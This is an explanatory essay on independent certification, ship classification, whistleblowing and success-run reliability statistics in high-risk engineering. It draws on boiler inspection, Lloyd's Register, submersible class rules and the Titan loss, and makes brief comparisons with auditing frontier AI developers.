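# Independent certification, classification and whistleblowing in high-risk engineering, and their use for advanced AI

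## What independent certification and whistleblowing are for

Independent certification and whistleblowing are two ways for people outside a company to find out how dangerous its technology is. Certification is a formal statement, by a body other than the maker, that a product, process or organisation meets a stated standard. Most of its influence comes from the examiner's ability to withhold it. A whistleblower is an insider who reports danger or wrongdoing to someone able to act on it, such as a senior manager, a regulator or a journalist. Shipping, aviation and nuclear power have long used both. Researchers and legislators now want to extend them to the developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Either or both can fail. The submersible *Titan* imploded in 2023, killing the five people aboard, after its operator had declined outside certification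 and dismissed an employee who warned about the hull.

### The information problem

The people who build a machine usually know its faults better than anyone who rides in it, works beside it or insures it, because they have the drawings, the test records and the memory of what went wrong in the workshop. But much of the harm falls on others. Bartrip's *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain* reproduces evidence given to a parliamentary committee in 1870 about a bobbin factory next door to a school. The factory's boiler burst while the children were in the playground, and the ruins buried 25 of them and crushed eight to death. The children could not judge the boiler and had no say in how the factory ran it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar position in AI, where users, insurers, investors and policymakers bear the risks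 of systems that they have little ability to scrutinise.

This also distorts competition. If buyers cannot tell a safe product from a dangerous one, a careless maker can advertise the same safety as a careful one while spending less on it. Brundage and colleagues expect this to happen among AI developers unless someone credible checks their claims.

Developers do not always know about the faults they fail to disclose. They have blind spots, and a close-knit team can talk itself out of its doubts. Developers also have good reasons to look for faults, since accidents bring lawsuits and lost customers. But a developer bears all the expense and delay of looking, and only part of the harm from an accident.

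Rare failures can take an enormous number of tests to find. If a fault causes a failure at random once in every 10,000 uses, a run of 1,000 tests will miss it about nine times in ten. More generally, if the chance of failure in each use is $p$, the chance of seeing no failure in $n$ independent tests is $(1-p)^n$, which falls to 5 per cent when $n$ is roughly $3/p$. To be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below one in 10,000, a tester therefore needs about 30,000 tests in a row without a failure. Nobody can do that with a ship or a pressure hull, so confidence has to come from the calculations behind the design, the quality of the materials, and the near misses and small anomalies along the way. The developer holds nearly all of that evidence, so an outsider who sees only the finished product learns little.

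### Three kinds of checking

ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for this field, sorts checks by who does them. In a first-party check, the maker, designer or owner examines its own product. In a second-party check, someone with a user's interest in the product, such as a customer, examines it. In a third-party check, the examiner is independent of the provider and has no user's interest in the product.

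The maker's own checks are the cheapest and have the best access, and every serious engineering firm does them, but they leave the firm judging itself. Hiring an outsider does not necessarily fix this, because under the ISO/IEC definitions a consultant who works on the maker's behalf and under its control is still doing a first-party check. A company can therefore truthfully say that outside experts looked at its product even when it controlled their work.

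A customer has a better motive, at least where its own safety is at stake. An airline can send engineers to a factory, but a passenger can't, and if every buyer examined the product itself, they would all pay for the same work. Customers also have no particular reason to protect bystanders, and the bobbin factory was presumably satisfied with its boiler until it burst.

A third-party check lets many people rely on one examination, including people who never buy from the maker. It costs money and takes time, so it makes most sense where failure would be serious. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) lists high risk from non-compliance among the circumstances that may justify it.

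ISO/IEC reserve the word "certification" for third parties, and they count regulators who protect consumers as second parties because such regulators act for users. Everyday usage is broader, so people also say that aviation authorities "certify" aircraft. The broader sense, which covers any body other than the maker, is more useful for comparing industries.

### Who does what in a certification system

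Before anyone can certify a product as safe, a standard-setter has to define "safe". *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a US government primer, uses an electric coffee pot to show how this can go wrong. A standard that covers only the cord does not establish that the pot is electrically safe, because it leaves out the heating element. The pot could pass every test and still shock its owner. The primer also distinguishes a design standard, which might require a water pipe to be copper of a certain gauge, from a performance standard, which sets the pressure the pipe must withstand and leaves the material to the maker. Carnahan and Phelps prefer performance standards where possible because they leave room for new designs.

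The certifier compares the product with the standard and issues or refuses a certificate. Certification involves more than testing because someone must decide whether the test results are good enough. The certifier can later repeat its checks and suspend or withdraw the certificate. Some organisations set standards but don't certify against them. ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, publishes standards and does no certification. Other organisations do both. A classification society, for example, is a non-governmental body that writes technical rules for vessels and checks vessels against them. The resulting certification, called classification or class, needs repeated surveys to stay valid.

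An accreditor checks whether a certifier is competent and impartial enough for its work. Accreditation is one step removed from the product. For example, the accreditor of a laboratory that tests coffee pots examines the laboratory's methods and staff, and may never test a coffee pot itself.

Makers seek voluntary certification because customers or insurers ask for it, but a regulator can make it compulsory. In 1890 the British Parliament turned a rule of Lloyd's Register, the London classification society, into law. The rule limited how heavily owners could load a ship, and the government authorised the society and two other bodies to survey ships for compliance. *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023), by the UK government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, draws on interviews with experts from fields including aerospace, nuclear safety and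 medical devices. It reports that certification was consistently among the last parts of governance to mature, which makes sense because a certifier needs an agreed standard to certify against.

An insurer has money at stake in whether a product is safe. Even without legal power, it can put pressure on the maker by charging more to cover an uncertified product or by refusing to cover it.

The accident investigator finds out why the others failed. Without competent investigation, the standard-setter doesn't learn what to put in the next standard. In Britain, until the 1880s, the only official inquiry into a factory boiler explosion was a coroner's inquest, which took place only if somebody had died. The engineer William Fairbairn complained to the 1870 committee that the jurors did not understand boilers, that most of the witnesses understood them even less, and that the verdict was almost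 always accidental death. He thought that owners often took such verdicts as "a licence for a repetition of neglect". Bartrip recounts an inquest at Oxford in 1869 where the jurors asked for a scientific investigation, and the coroner replied that he had no authority to pay for one.

### Where the practice came from

Independent certification is older than most safety regulation, and it began with people who stood to lose money.

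In the mid-eighteenth century, a London underwriter (someone who insures a voyage in return for a premium) could either inspect a ship himself or trust what others told him about it. In 1760, customers of Edward Lloyd's coffee house formed a society to inspect ships for them all, and in 1764 it published its first Register Book. According to the University of Oxford's case study *The “A1” Reputation of the Lloyd’s Register of Shipping*, surveyors graded each hull with a vowel, from A to U, and the equipment and rigging with a number from 1 to 4. The best ships were "A1". Underwriters wanted the grades for setting premiums, and merchants wanted them for choosing a ship for their cargo. Their subscriptions to the book funded the surveyors, according to Lloyd’s Register, the society's modern successor, and builders paid nothing to have a ship listed.

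The arrangement gave the surveyors little reason to flatter a shipbuilder, but it had its own bias. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Our history* names shipowners and merchants among the society's members, but almost all of the eleven men on the society's governing committee were underwriters. Subscribers who showed the book to outsiders faced fines. In 1797 the society decided that a ship built in London could stay in the first class for thirteen years, but an identical ship built in another British port could stay for only eight. Shipowners were furious, and in 1799 a rival society began its own register. The two books competed for more than thirty years, and both lost readers and money. By 1833 they had 238 subscribers between them.

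The two registers merged in 1834 under a committee of eight merchants, eight underwriters and eight shipowners, and subscriptions rose to 721. Some of that rise must be due to price, since an ordinary subscription now cost three guineas and the underwriters had been charging ten. Still, the reform lasted. When the owners of a steamer sued the society in 1878 for suspending their ship's classification, they lost, and the judge held that its chief duty was "not to shipowners, but to the public" who relied on the classification.

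Steam boilers posed the problem on land. Britain recorded 104 boiler explosions in the 1840s, which killed 209 people, and 483 in the 1860s, which killed 710. Bartrip accepts that better records and wider use of steam explain part of the increase, but deaths grew faster than the horsepower of stationary engines. According to the Science Museum Group's *Manchester Steam Users Association*, Fairbairn and others set up an association in Manchester in the mid-1850s whose members subscribed to have engineers inspect their boilers. Members included cotton manufacturers, metal founders and saw mills. These boiler owners wanted the information and paid for it themselves, so the scheme worked for owners who cared enough to join but did nothing about the rest.

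Insurance gave owners another reason to let an inspector in. An English company began selling inspection and insurance together in 1859, and the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company brought the combination to the United States in 1866. According to Munich Re, Hartford's founders saw the insurance as both an incentive to inspect and a guarantee of the inspection's quality. A bad inspector would cost the company money. The owner paid for the inspection through the premium, and the insurer now wanted the inspector's findings as much as the owner did.

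Insurers seem to have taken inspection seriously. Fitch's paper for actuaries, *Some Distinctive Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting* (about 1916), put inspection costs at roughly half of all premium income and warned that cutting them could raise losses by much more than it saved. In 1915, inspectors found 178,992 defects and judged 22,077 of them dangerous. It is harder to say how many explosions this prevented. Fitch wrote only that the repairs had "probably" prevented some very disastrous ones, and owners who insured their boilers may have been more careful to begin with.

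Fire insurers also came to rely on independent inspection as electricity spread. The companies contracted to insure the 1893 Chicago World's Fair considered refusing, because builders had run miles of untried wiring through highly flammable plaster buildings. Local underwriters' associations sent for William Merrill, a young electrical inspector from Boston, and wrote the policies based at least partly on his inspections. In 1894 he opened a small testing laboratory above a Chicago fire station. UL Research Institutes' *Our History* says it had $350 of equipment and "modest support" from two regional organisations of fire underwriters. The laboratory became Underwriters Laboratories, or UL, whose mark now appears on electrical goods worldwide.

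At first, the insurers wanted the information and paid for most of it, with some help from equipment manufacturers. Underwriters Laboratories' *Engineering Progress* (2016), the organisation's authorised history, records 75 tests in 1895 on a budget of $3,000, or about $40 a test. In 1917 the laboratory separated financially from the national fire underwriters' board and came to depend on fees from the manufacturers whose products it tested. They paid whether the product passed or failed, and around that time about half failed. The authorised history treats the change as a gain in independence, but relying on those fees also gave the laboratory a conflict of interest that recurs in almost every modern certification system.

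The laboratory's first test report, in March 1894, was on asbestos paper. Merrill found it fireproof, as the manufacturer claimed, but not waterproof enough to serve as insulation. The work of UL and other fire experts later helped make asbestos popular in houses and schools, and it killed people who breathed its dust. The fire tests were sound, but nobody had asked the laboratory to test whether asbestos harmed the lungs.

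### Why an insider's report is a second source

A certifier usually sees only what the company shows it, because the company chooses the sample, schedules the visit and hands over the files. Brundage and colleagues note that the less demanding kinds of AI audit rely heavily on information from the company, and that developers can influence the timing, scope and publication of outside assessments. They also describe internal pressure on safety teams to narrow their questions or sign off early. An auditor who reads such a team's final report may be unable to tell which questions the team dropped.

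Nineteenth-century factory hands sometimes put bricks on a boiler's safety valve to hold it shut and raise the pressure. Inspections caught some such abuses, and insurers' inspectors in the United States counted 1,489 overloaded safety valves in 1915. But they could only count valves that were overloaded on the day they visited. If someone removed the brick before the inspector arrived and put it back afterwards, the inspection record would show a sound boiler, although the worker who tended it would know the record was wrong.

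So an employee can supply information missing from the records, such as a failed test that nobody filed, a repair that was recorded but never made, or a warning that a manager told someone to delete. An outside examiner who didn't know about the problem could search for months without finding it, but may be able to confirm it in an afternoon once an insider has pointed to it.

Insiders are fallible too. Most see only one part of a project, and some misread what they see or have a grievance against their employer. Someone who has worked on a single design may not know whether its problems are ordinary, while a surveyor who has inspected a hundred hulls has a better sense of that. It helps to have both, because the certifier can check an insider's report and the insider can correct a certifier whom the company has misled. An insider's report also needs to reach someone with the skill to understand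 it and the power to act. Making the report often exposes the insider to dismissal, a lawsuit or other retaliation, unless the law protects the disclosure and someone enforces that law.

Having both certification and whistleblowing is much better than having one only if they don't fail together. But managers who don't want to hear bad news have a motive both to keep certifiers out and to punish staff who complain, so certifiers can remain ignorant and employees silent for the same reason.

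## How a classification society approves a vessel

A classification society's engineers check the drawings before the vessel is built, and its surveyors watch the builder test the materials, the hull and the finished vessel. This gives the builder fewer chances to choose what the society sees. Surveyors return every year for as long as the owner keeps the vessel in class.

Submersibles are a small part of this work. The American Bureau of Shipping's *Pressure Hull Requirements for Passenger Submersibles* (2024), a presentation to the US Coast Guard, says the society has classed around 100 of them since the 1960s and had 30 in class at the time. The society published the first class rules for crewed submersibles in 1968, after the US Navy, the Coast Guard and the industry asked for them. DNV's *Manned submersibles* advertises classification even for craft that dive to 6,000 metres and more.

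Suppose that a builder wants class for a new five-seat submersible that will carry passengers to 1,000 metres.

### Drawings and materials

The builder first chooses a society, and with it a set of rules. Societies revise their rules often, and the date of the building contract determines which changes apply. The American Bureau of Shipping's *Rules for Building and Classing Underwater Vehicles, Systems and Hyperbaric Facilities* (2026) added a paragraph on risk assessment that applies to contracts from January 2026. The list of changes includes none to the hull's proof test, the viewport limits or the reserve of breathing gas.

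The designer sends the society drawings, calculations and the conditions the craft is meant for, such as the strongest current, the number of passengers and whether it will dive at night. The society's engineers check all this against the rules. *Who Rules the Future?* (Fuhrmann, 2026) reports that societies are now building their rules into shipyards' design software, so that designers can check compliance as they work. The head of the Korean Register describes its role as shifting from "technical gatekeeper" to "proactive technical partner". Checking during design should catch mistakes earlier, but a society that helps shape a design may later have to judge its own advice.

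The American Bureau of Shipping's *Rules for Building and Classing Underwater Vehicles, Systems and Hyperbaric Facilities* (2024) list the materials a builder may use for the pressure hull: particular grades of steel, stainless steel, aluminium and titanium, plus acrylic plastic. A builder who wants to use an unlisted material, such as carbon fibre, needs the society to approve the material's specification before construction starts, which is much harder when no recognised standard covers it.

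The rules also fix how the designer works out a safe depth. A hollow sphere under outside pressure can fail because the metal yields or because the shell buckles. For a sphere of outer radius $R$ and wall thickness $t$, the rules calculate a pressure for each:

$$P_y = \frac{2\sigma_y t}{R}, \qquad P_e = \frac{2E}{\sqrt{3(1-\nu^2)}}\left(\frac{t}{R}\right)^2$$

Here $\sigma_y$ is the metal's yield strength, $E$ its stiffness and $\nu$ its Poisson's ratio, which measures how much it bulges sideways when squeezed. If the buckling pressure $P_e$ is higher than the yield pressure $P_y$, the limit pressure is

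$$P_c = \frac{0.7391\,P_y}{\sqrt{1+\left(\dfrac{P_y}{0.3\,P_e}\right)^2}}$$

and the submersible may work at no more than 67 per cent of that. The limit comes out below both $P_y$ and $P_e$, which leaves some room for the fact that no real sphere is perfectly round. For a sphere of one metre radius in HY-80, a US Navy steel, a wall about 22 millimetres thick would do for 1,000 metres.

A surveyor watches the tests on the steel. Plates thicker than 12.7 millimetres need an ultrasonic scan for hidden flaws, and samples have to pass an impact test in the cold, because some steels turn brittle at low temperatures. Each plate carries an identification mark, which the builder copies onto the pieces cut from it so that the surveyor can trace any part of the hull back to a test report.

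Viewports get even closer attention. Each acrylic window comes with five certificates, which cover its design, raw material, material tests, pressure test and fabrication. The surveyor watches the window hold its design pressure for at least an hour, and any visible crack means rejection. Windows also have a fixed life of 10,000 pressure cycles or 40,000 hours under pressure. A tourist craft making six dives a day would reach 10,000 cycles in under five years. Even if it has only been in storage, a window expires 20 years after manufacture, or after ten if any of the stress on it is tensile.

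### Tests and trials

When the hull is complete, the builder tests it twice at the pressure found at 1.25 times its design depth, again with the surveyor watching. The 1,000-metre submersible must therefore withstand the pressure at 1,250 metres. If a spherical hull's design pressure is the highest the formula allows, the test reaches about 84 per cent of the calculated limit pressure.

Surviving two pressurisations is weak evidence about a hull that will make hundreds of dives. The society probably learns more from the strain gauges that the builder fits at the hull's hard spots and discontinuities. The designer has to compare the measured stresses with the calculated ones and justify any difference of more than 10 per cent. If the two agree, the society has more reason to trust the calculations for untested conditions, including fatigue, the slow damage caused by repeated loading. DNV's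 *Part 3 Pressure hull and structures* bases fatigue strength on the greatest pressure in normal operation, because the hull is exposed to that pressure repeatedly.

After the proof test, inspectors examine the welds for cracks and measure how round the hull is. The society keeps those measurements as a reference for the rest of the submersible's life.

The life-support trial is run with the hatches closed and, normally, every seat filled. Oxygen must stay between 18 and 23 per cent of the air, and carbon dioxide at or below 0.5 per cent. The submersible must carry enough breathing gas and carbon dioxide absorbent for the planned dive plus at least 72 hours, in case it cannot surface and has to wait for rescue. The rules assume that each person uses 0.038 kilograms of oxygen an hour, so the reserve for five people is 13.7 kilograms. The society can accept a 24-hour reserve at shallow sites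 within reach of scuba divers, if the divers can get to the support vessel within an hour. In DNV's *Exploring the Deep Blue with submersibles*, a surveyor gives a higher figure of at least 96 hours for leisure and research craft that normally operate for ten hours. The submersible must also carry a separate emergency supply, with a mask for each person, in case the cabin air becomes unsafe. This supply must last one and a half times as long as the ascent, and at least two hours.

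Finally, a crew takes the finished submersible down to its design depth in the surveyor's presence. They stop at about 30 metres to look for leaks, and then at every fifth of the design depth, here every 200 metres. At each stop they check the valves and the accessible welds and closures. If the water at the trial site is too shallow, the society records the depth the craft reached as its "rated depth", and the owner can increase this rating later with a deeper dive.

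The submersible then receives its class notation, a short code that shows insurers and others what the society has approved. Here it would be "✠A1 Passenger Submersible". The cross means that the society surveyed the submersible during construction. A submersible that it first classed after construction gets the same notation without the cross.

Class also limits how a vessel may be used. A passenger submersible needs a dedicated support team on the surface, and it may normally dive only where the sea bed is no deeper than 105 per cent of its rated depth. For this one, the limit would be 1,050 metres. If it lost buoyancy and sank, it would come to rest close to a depth that its hull has already withstood.

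### Keeping class

Every year a surveyor examines the hatches, seals, viewports, welds and valves, and the submersible makes an operational dive to test its systems. At longer intervals it has a more thorough "special" survey. Workers strip coatings and insulation from selected parts of the hull, inspectors test highly stressed parts such as the lifting lugs for hidden damage, and the submersible dives to full depth with the surveyor present. The surveyor can also ask for new measurements of the hull's roundness and compare them with the originals, which may reveal a change too slow to notice by eye. Ordinary ships have a special survey every five years. The American Bureau of Shipping's *Rules for Survey After Construction* set separate intervals for underwater vehicles.

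When a surveyor finds a fault, the society can impose a condition of class, which requires the owner to make a repair by a set date, without stopping the vessel. If the owner misses that date or a survey, the society can suspend the vessel's class and eventually withdraw it. The American Bureau of Shipping's *Rules for Conditions of Classification* covers suspension and cancellation in a general chapter that applies to submersibles as well as cargo ships. The threat of losing class is weaker if the owner can move to a more lenient society instead of making the repair.

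A vessel can stay in class through several owners and a complete change of use. The American Bureau of Shipping classed the steel submersible *Antipodes* in 1973, when it was built to carry commercial divers, and it worked in the North Sea oil fields for several years. Between 1995 and 1997, under the society's survey, a later owner removed the divers' compartment and converted the submersible to carry five people. In 1999 surveyors oversaw changes to its electrical and life-support systems before it took tourists diving in Milford Sound, New Zealand. It was still in class when OceanGate bought it in 2009. OceanGate later built *Titan* but never had it classed.

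### Inspecting for governments

Classification societies also issue certificates that every ship in international trade needs by law, covering matters such as fire protection, lifeboats and pollution. The flag state, the country where the ship is registered and whose law governs it at sea, is responsible for issuing them. Many flag states have far more ships than inspectors, so they authorise classification societies to inspect ships and issue certificates on their behalf. A society with this authority is called a "recognised organisation". Britain's 1890 law on loading ships was an early example of this arrangement.

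One surveyor may check a vessel against both the society's own rules, for the class survey, and the flag state's law, for the statutory survey, on the same visit. The flag state remains responsible for the result of the statutory survey. The arrangement saves governments from building up the same expertise, but it leaves them less able to tell whether a society is doing the job well.

Classification societies vary in quality, so "classed" means little without the society's name. More than 50 organisations offer classification, but the twelve members of the International Association of Classification Societies (IACS) class about 90 per cent of the world's merchant tonnage. IACS develops minimum technical requirements and helps governments and international bodies interpret regulations.

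### Why owners want class

Much of the pressure to have a vessel classed is commercial. Insurers commonly require class, and so do banks that lend against ships. If a ship loses class, its owner can lose insurance and breach the loan terms. Port inspectors also check the certificates of visiting ships and can detain a ship they think is unsafe. Reputation matters too, at least where customers are nervous. Maritime Reporter (1989) described owners of tourist submarines seeking class because their profits depended on safety.

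These pressures are weaker for a small submersible. Its owner may not need a bank loan, and it can travel to the dive site on another ship or under tow without attracting much attention in port. According to *Submersible implosion and loss of life*, the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's report on *Titan*, Canada does not routinely inspect foreign vessels below 500 gross tonnage but may visit one if something raises concern. The flag state is therefore the most likely body to require classification. The Bahamas, the Cayman Islands and Japan require it for submersibles.

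The United States comes close to the same result through Coast Guard guidance, which calls for passenger submersibles to have a pressure hull that meets either the American Bureau of Shipping's rules or a standard from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers. The guidance covers submersibles that carry at least one paying passenger and either fly the US flag or operate under US jurisdiction. It does not cover foreign-flagged craft in international waters.

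### The international guidelines

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, issued guidelines for passenger submersibles in 2001 (MSC/Circ. 981). Under the guidelines, the flag state should make sure the pressure hull meets the requirements of a recognised organisation. It should then issue a document listing the design and construction standards used and, after an initial survey, a safety compliance certificate. The operator should also follow the International Safety Management Code, the IMO's standard for how shipping companies manage safety.

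A submersible that met all of this would have had substantial outside scrutiny. But MSC/Circ. 981 is a circular, or advice from an IMO committee. No treaty makes it compulsory, including the IMO's main safety treaty, the Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea, so it is binding only where a state writes it into its own law.

Canada's experience shows that a state can do little by endorsing the guidelines without enacting them. After concerns arose in 2004 about passenger submersibles at a forest reserve in Ontario, the transport department adopted a policy in 2005 to implement the circular. In April 2026 it issued a bulletin setting out requirements for passenger submersibles in Canadian waters. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada called both "steps in the right direction" but said that neither is enforceable. It recommended that Canada press the IMO to put the guidelines into a convention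 or code. It also recommended that Canada require compliance from every crewed submersible that is registered in Canada, works with a Canadian support ship or operates in Canada's waters or exclusive economic zone.

Another weakness of the guidelines is that they rely on a flag state to issue the certificates. *Titan* had no flag, so no government was responsible for issuing them.

### What class leaves to the operator

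A class certificate mainly records that a vessel's design, construction and condition met the society's rules when a surveyor last checked them. The surveyor is present for a few days a year. The rest of the year, the operator decides who pilots the submersible, whether the weather is good enough to dive and what to do about an odd noise heard on the last dive.

The rules do cover some of these decisions. The American Bureau of Shipping requires the operator of a passenger submersible to investigate each dive site for hazards and give the pilot a written report before the first dive there. But no surveyor has to be there when the pilot decides whether to act on the report, so a careless operator could keep a sound submersible in class for some time.

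Government certification can cover more than classification does. An older US National Academies study of tourist submersibles described the Coast Guard as judging the design, the operation, the dive site and the operator's qualifications together. Classification also applies only to the vessel that holds it. On *Titan*'s last expedition, the support ship, *Polar Prince*, was classed by DNV, but that classification did not cover the submersible the ship was towing.

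## Assessing a technology for which no rules exist

Classification rules are based on experience with earlier vessels, so they fit a new design only as far as it resembles the old ones. A steel sphere with acrylic windows is easy to assess. For a 3D-printed valve, or an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and cruises like an aeroplane, some existing rules make no sense and some necessary ones haven't been written. The certifier then has to work out what would count as safe for this design and what evidence could show it.

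### Technology qualification

Technology qualification is a procedure for producing evidence that a technology not covered by existing rules works within stated limits. DNV publishes a general recommended practice for this, DNV-RP-A203. Havtil, Norway's offshore safety regulator, accepts the practice as a way to satisfy its rule on new technology, which also covers familiar products in new uses. The guideline *Additive manufacturing* (2017), published when DNV was called DNV GL, explains the steps and applies them to 3D-printed metal parts for pressure equipment.

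A manufacturer that wants to 3D-print a valve body for a ship first writes down what the valve is for, the pressures and temperatures it will face, how long it should last and how reliable it has to be. All later evidence holds only within these limits, so evidence that qualifies the valve for cold seawater does not qualify it for hot acid.

The team then breaks the technology into parts and rates the novelty of each. The rating depends on how much experience the industry has with both the technology itself and its application, meaning the part's purpose and surroundings.

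| Experience with the application | Proven technology | Limited field history | New or unproven technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Limited knowledge | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| New | 3 | 4 | 4 |

A rating of 1 means no new technical uncertainties, 2 means some, 3 means new technical challenges, and 4 means demanding ones. A proven pump in an entirely new setting gets a 3, the same as an unproven pump in a familiar setting. DNV GL rates 3D-printed pressure equipment 3 or 4.

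Parts rated 1 go through ordinary design and quality control, and the rest go on to the later steps. A team that wrongly rates a part 1 could therefore miss an important fault. DNV GL recommends at least a simplified assessment of the familiar parts too, because a new part can affect an old one in unforeseen ways.

Next, in the failure analysis, the team lists the ways each novel part could fail, with the causes, likelihood and consequences. A printed valve might contain tiny voids, be weaker in one direction than another, or vary from one print run to the next. If the team decides not to pursue a risk, it has to record why.

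The team then plans how to deal with each remaining risk, through tests, calculations or records of past use. It also sets the pass marks now, because they are harder to move if they are fixed before the results are in. After carrying out the plan, the team compares the results with the original requirements and judges how much margin is left. If the valve must hold 100 bar, the margin looks comfortable when samples burst at between 180 and 240 bar, but not when they burst at between 105 and 240, even though every sample passed. The team can then approve the design, change it and repeat some of the steps, or abandon it.

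A certifier can issue a statement of feasibility after the failure analysis, an endorsement of the plan, and a technology certificate at the end. The first two come before the planned tests, so a buyer needs to know which document a developer holds. DNV GL treats third parties as optional, so a company can follow every step of DNV-RP-A203 with no outside check on its work.

Full qualification is also slow. DNV GL describes the process as "elaborate, detailed and expensive" and suggests that makers of printed parts use its principles for a preliminary assessment before they seek approval.

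### Approval in principle

Developers often need to show investors or regulators something long before a design is finished. Classification societies offer them approval in principle. The American Bureau of Shipping (ABS) *Guidance Notes on Review and Approval of Novel Concepts* (2003) define this as a statement that a novel design complies with the intent of the society's rules or other appropriate codes, subject to a list of conditions.

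To get one, the developer has to identify the relevant ways the design could fail and show that it has at least considered them. A qualitative risk assessment, in which experts discuss what could go wrong without calculating exact probabilities, is usually enough. ABS compares the risks with those that shipping and the offshore industry already accept. It also checks whether surveyors can reach and inspect the new parts, since a design that nobody can inspect would be hard to keep in class.

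ABS calls the set of conditions an "Approval Road Map", which its *Approval in Principle and Novel Concept Classification* (2017) describes as a list of the work the developer must complete and submit to obtain final class approval. That work can include most of the difficult engineering, such as detailed calculations and prototype tests. Even after final approval, ABS may survey a novel vessel more often or more thoroughly until it has a satisfactory service record. The 2003 guidance treats an application as new until it has completed at least one full five-year survey cycle.

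Approval in principle means that an outside expert found no fundamental obstacle in an early design. Lloyd's Register's *Approval in Principle* advertises it as giving investors confidence, but warns on the same page that it does not guarantee regulatory approval or that the design can meet any code or standard. A developer who announces an "approval" without its conditions can easily mislead the public.

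### Special conditions in aviation

Aviation regulators usually keep the existing rules and add to them. When an aircraft has a novel feature that the rules don't adequately cover, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can write special conditions, which are extra requirements for that design. They must provide a level of safety equivalent to that of the ordinary rules. When a rule exists but the design does not literally comply with it, the FAA can make a finding of equivalent safety and accept the design if other features make up for the difference.

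According to The Air Current, the FAA first planned to certify winged electric air taxis as small aeroplanes with special conditions. In April 2022 it decided to treat them as a "special class" instead, which meant putting together a full set of requirements for each model.

The FAA's *Airworthiness Criteria* (2024) sets out those requirements for an air taxi by the Californian company Joby. The aircraft carries a pilot and four passengers and has six tilting electric engines, which let it take off vertically and then cruise on its wings. The FAA reused existing rules for small aeroplanes, engines and propellers where they fitted and wrote new ones elsewhere.

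Some existing terms were based on assumptions about older aircraft. "Loss of thrust", for example, traditionally meant complete engine failure. On Joby's aircraft, a computer controls all six engines, so a fault could also produce too much thrust or leave an engine pointing the wrong way. The FAA replaced the term with "critical change of thrust", which covers both amount and direction.

The emergency landing rule shows what "equivalent" can mean in practice. The FAA required that Joby's aircraft still be able to steer to a landing area and protect its occupants from serious injury when it no longer has enough power to keep flying safely. It did not require the aircraft to glide, as an aeroplane can without power, or to descend with the air turning its rotor, as a helicopter can.

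The FAA published a draft and received comments from 46 organisations and individuals, including rival manufacturers, a pilots' union and foreign regulators. Several wanted a higher safety target, and the FAA added an optional one, under which the aircraft must be able to reach its planned destination or an alternate after any failure not shown to be extremely improbable. Public comment is an advantage over technology qualification, where the developer and the certifier normally agree the plan between themselves, so competitors cannot point out what it missed.

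It has also taken a long time. Joby applied in November 2018, and the FAA issued the final criteria more than five years later. In November 2026, AIN's *Joby and Archer Push eVTOL Passenger Flights to 2027* (2026) reported that FAA pilots had still not begun the flight tests that count towards certification. Joby expects them to start training on the aircraft in the first half of 2027, and the tests typically take six to 18 months. Joby is partly responsible for the delay, because it has not finished its own testing. It says that a federal trial programme allows commercial flights before the aircraft is certified, once the FAA's test pilots have started flying it for certification.

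### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. Its author starts with the main claim and divides it into smaller claims until each is narrow enough to support with evidence. For a submersible, the main claim might be that the hull will not collapse at 1,000 metres. This depends on the metal being as strong as the designer assumed, which test certificates can support, and on the calculations being right, which strain measurements can support. It also depends on the hull not weakening unnoticed between surveys. If the only evidence for this last claim is that nothing has gone wrong so far, an examiner can see that it lacks adequate support.

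A safety case suits new technology because it doesn't need a detailed rulebook. Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil and gas installations after the fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. However, the developer or operator writes the case, and someone who already believes a system is safe may look only for evidence that supports this belief.

In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard, although the fleet had a recently completed safety case. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that a competent safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss. The people involved had widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, because it had flown successfully for some thirty years.

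### What a run of successes can prove

The calculation behind the figure of 30,000 tests for a one-in-10,000 failure rate works for any target, as long as the trials are independent and identical. To claim with confidence $C$ that each trial succeeds with a probability of at least $R$, a tester needs a run of $n$ successes so long that a less reliable product would have had a chance of no more than $1-C$ of getting through it. That means $R^n \le 1-C$, or

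$$n \ge \frac{\ln(1-C)}{\ln(R)}$$

Quality Digest, a trade magazine, describes this as one of the most common justifications for sample sizes in pass-or-fail testing. To show 99 per cent reliability with 90 per cent confidence, the sum is

$$n = \frac{\ln(0.10)}{\ln(0.99)} = \frac{-2.3026}{-0.01005} \approx 229.1$$

so the tester needs 230 trials without a failure. Showing 90 per cent reliability takes only 22, but 99.9 per cent takes 2,302. Each extra nine multiplies the work by about ten.

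A reliability of 99 per cent per dive is far too low for carrying passengers. A tourist submersible that made six dives a day with a one per cent chance of disaster on each would last about 17 days on average. Showing 99.9 per cent reliability at one dive a day would take more than six years without a single failure. Accendo Reliability, a site for reliability engineers, warns against lowering the confidence level to keep such a claim.

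A different statistical method doesn't reduce the number of trials much by itself. *Attribute Reliability and the Success Run* (1997) develops a Bayesian version, which combines the test results with a starting belief about the product. If the tester starts by treating every reliability from zero to 100 per cent as equally likely, the number of trials falls from 230 to 229. To reduce it much further, the tester needs to know something about how the product works.

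### Why one hull's dives are not separate trials

A company's record of 230 dives in the same submersible provides little evidence about the next hull it builds, because every dive used the same hull, with the same manufacturing flaws. The record may not even be good evidence about the next dive, because each dive can weaken the hull slightly. The dives therefore can't be treated as 230 independent, identical trials.

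If a hull will always fail on its 300th dive, the formula would seem to show 99 per cent reliability after 230 successes, even though the hull has used up more than three-quarters of its life. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada concluded that damage probably built up in *Titan*'s carbon-fibre hull with each dive, so its successful dives also brought it closer to failure.

When a product wears out with use, a proper trial lasts the product's whole service life. *Sample size required for no failures*, from the documentation for the statistical software reliability, gives the example of LEDs that must survive a million on-off cycles. Testing uses up most or all of each LED's life, so the tester has to take a sample and sell the rest. A submersible builder using the same method would need 230 hulls and would have to wear out every one.

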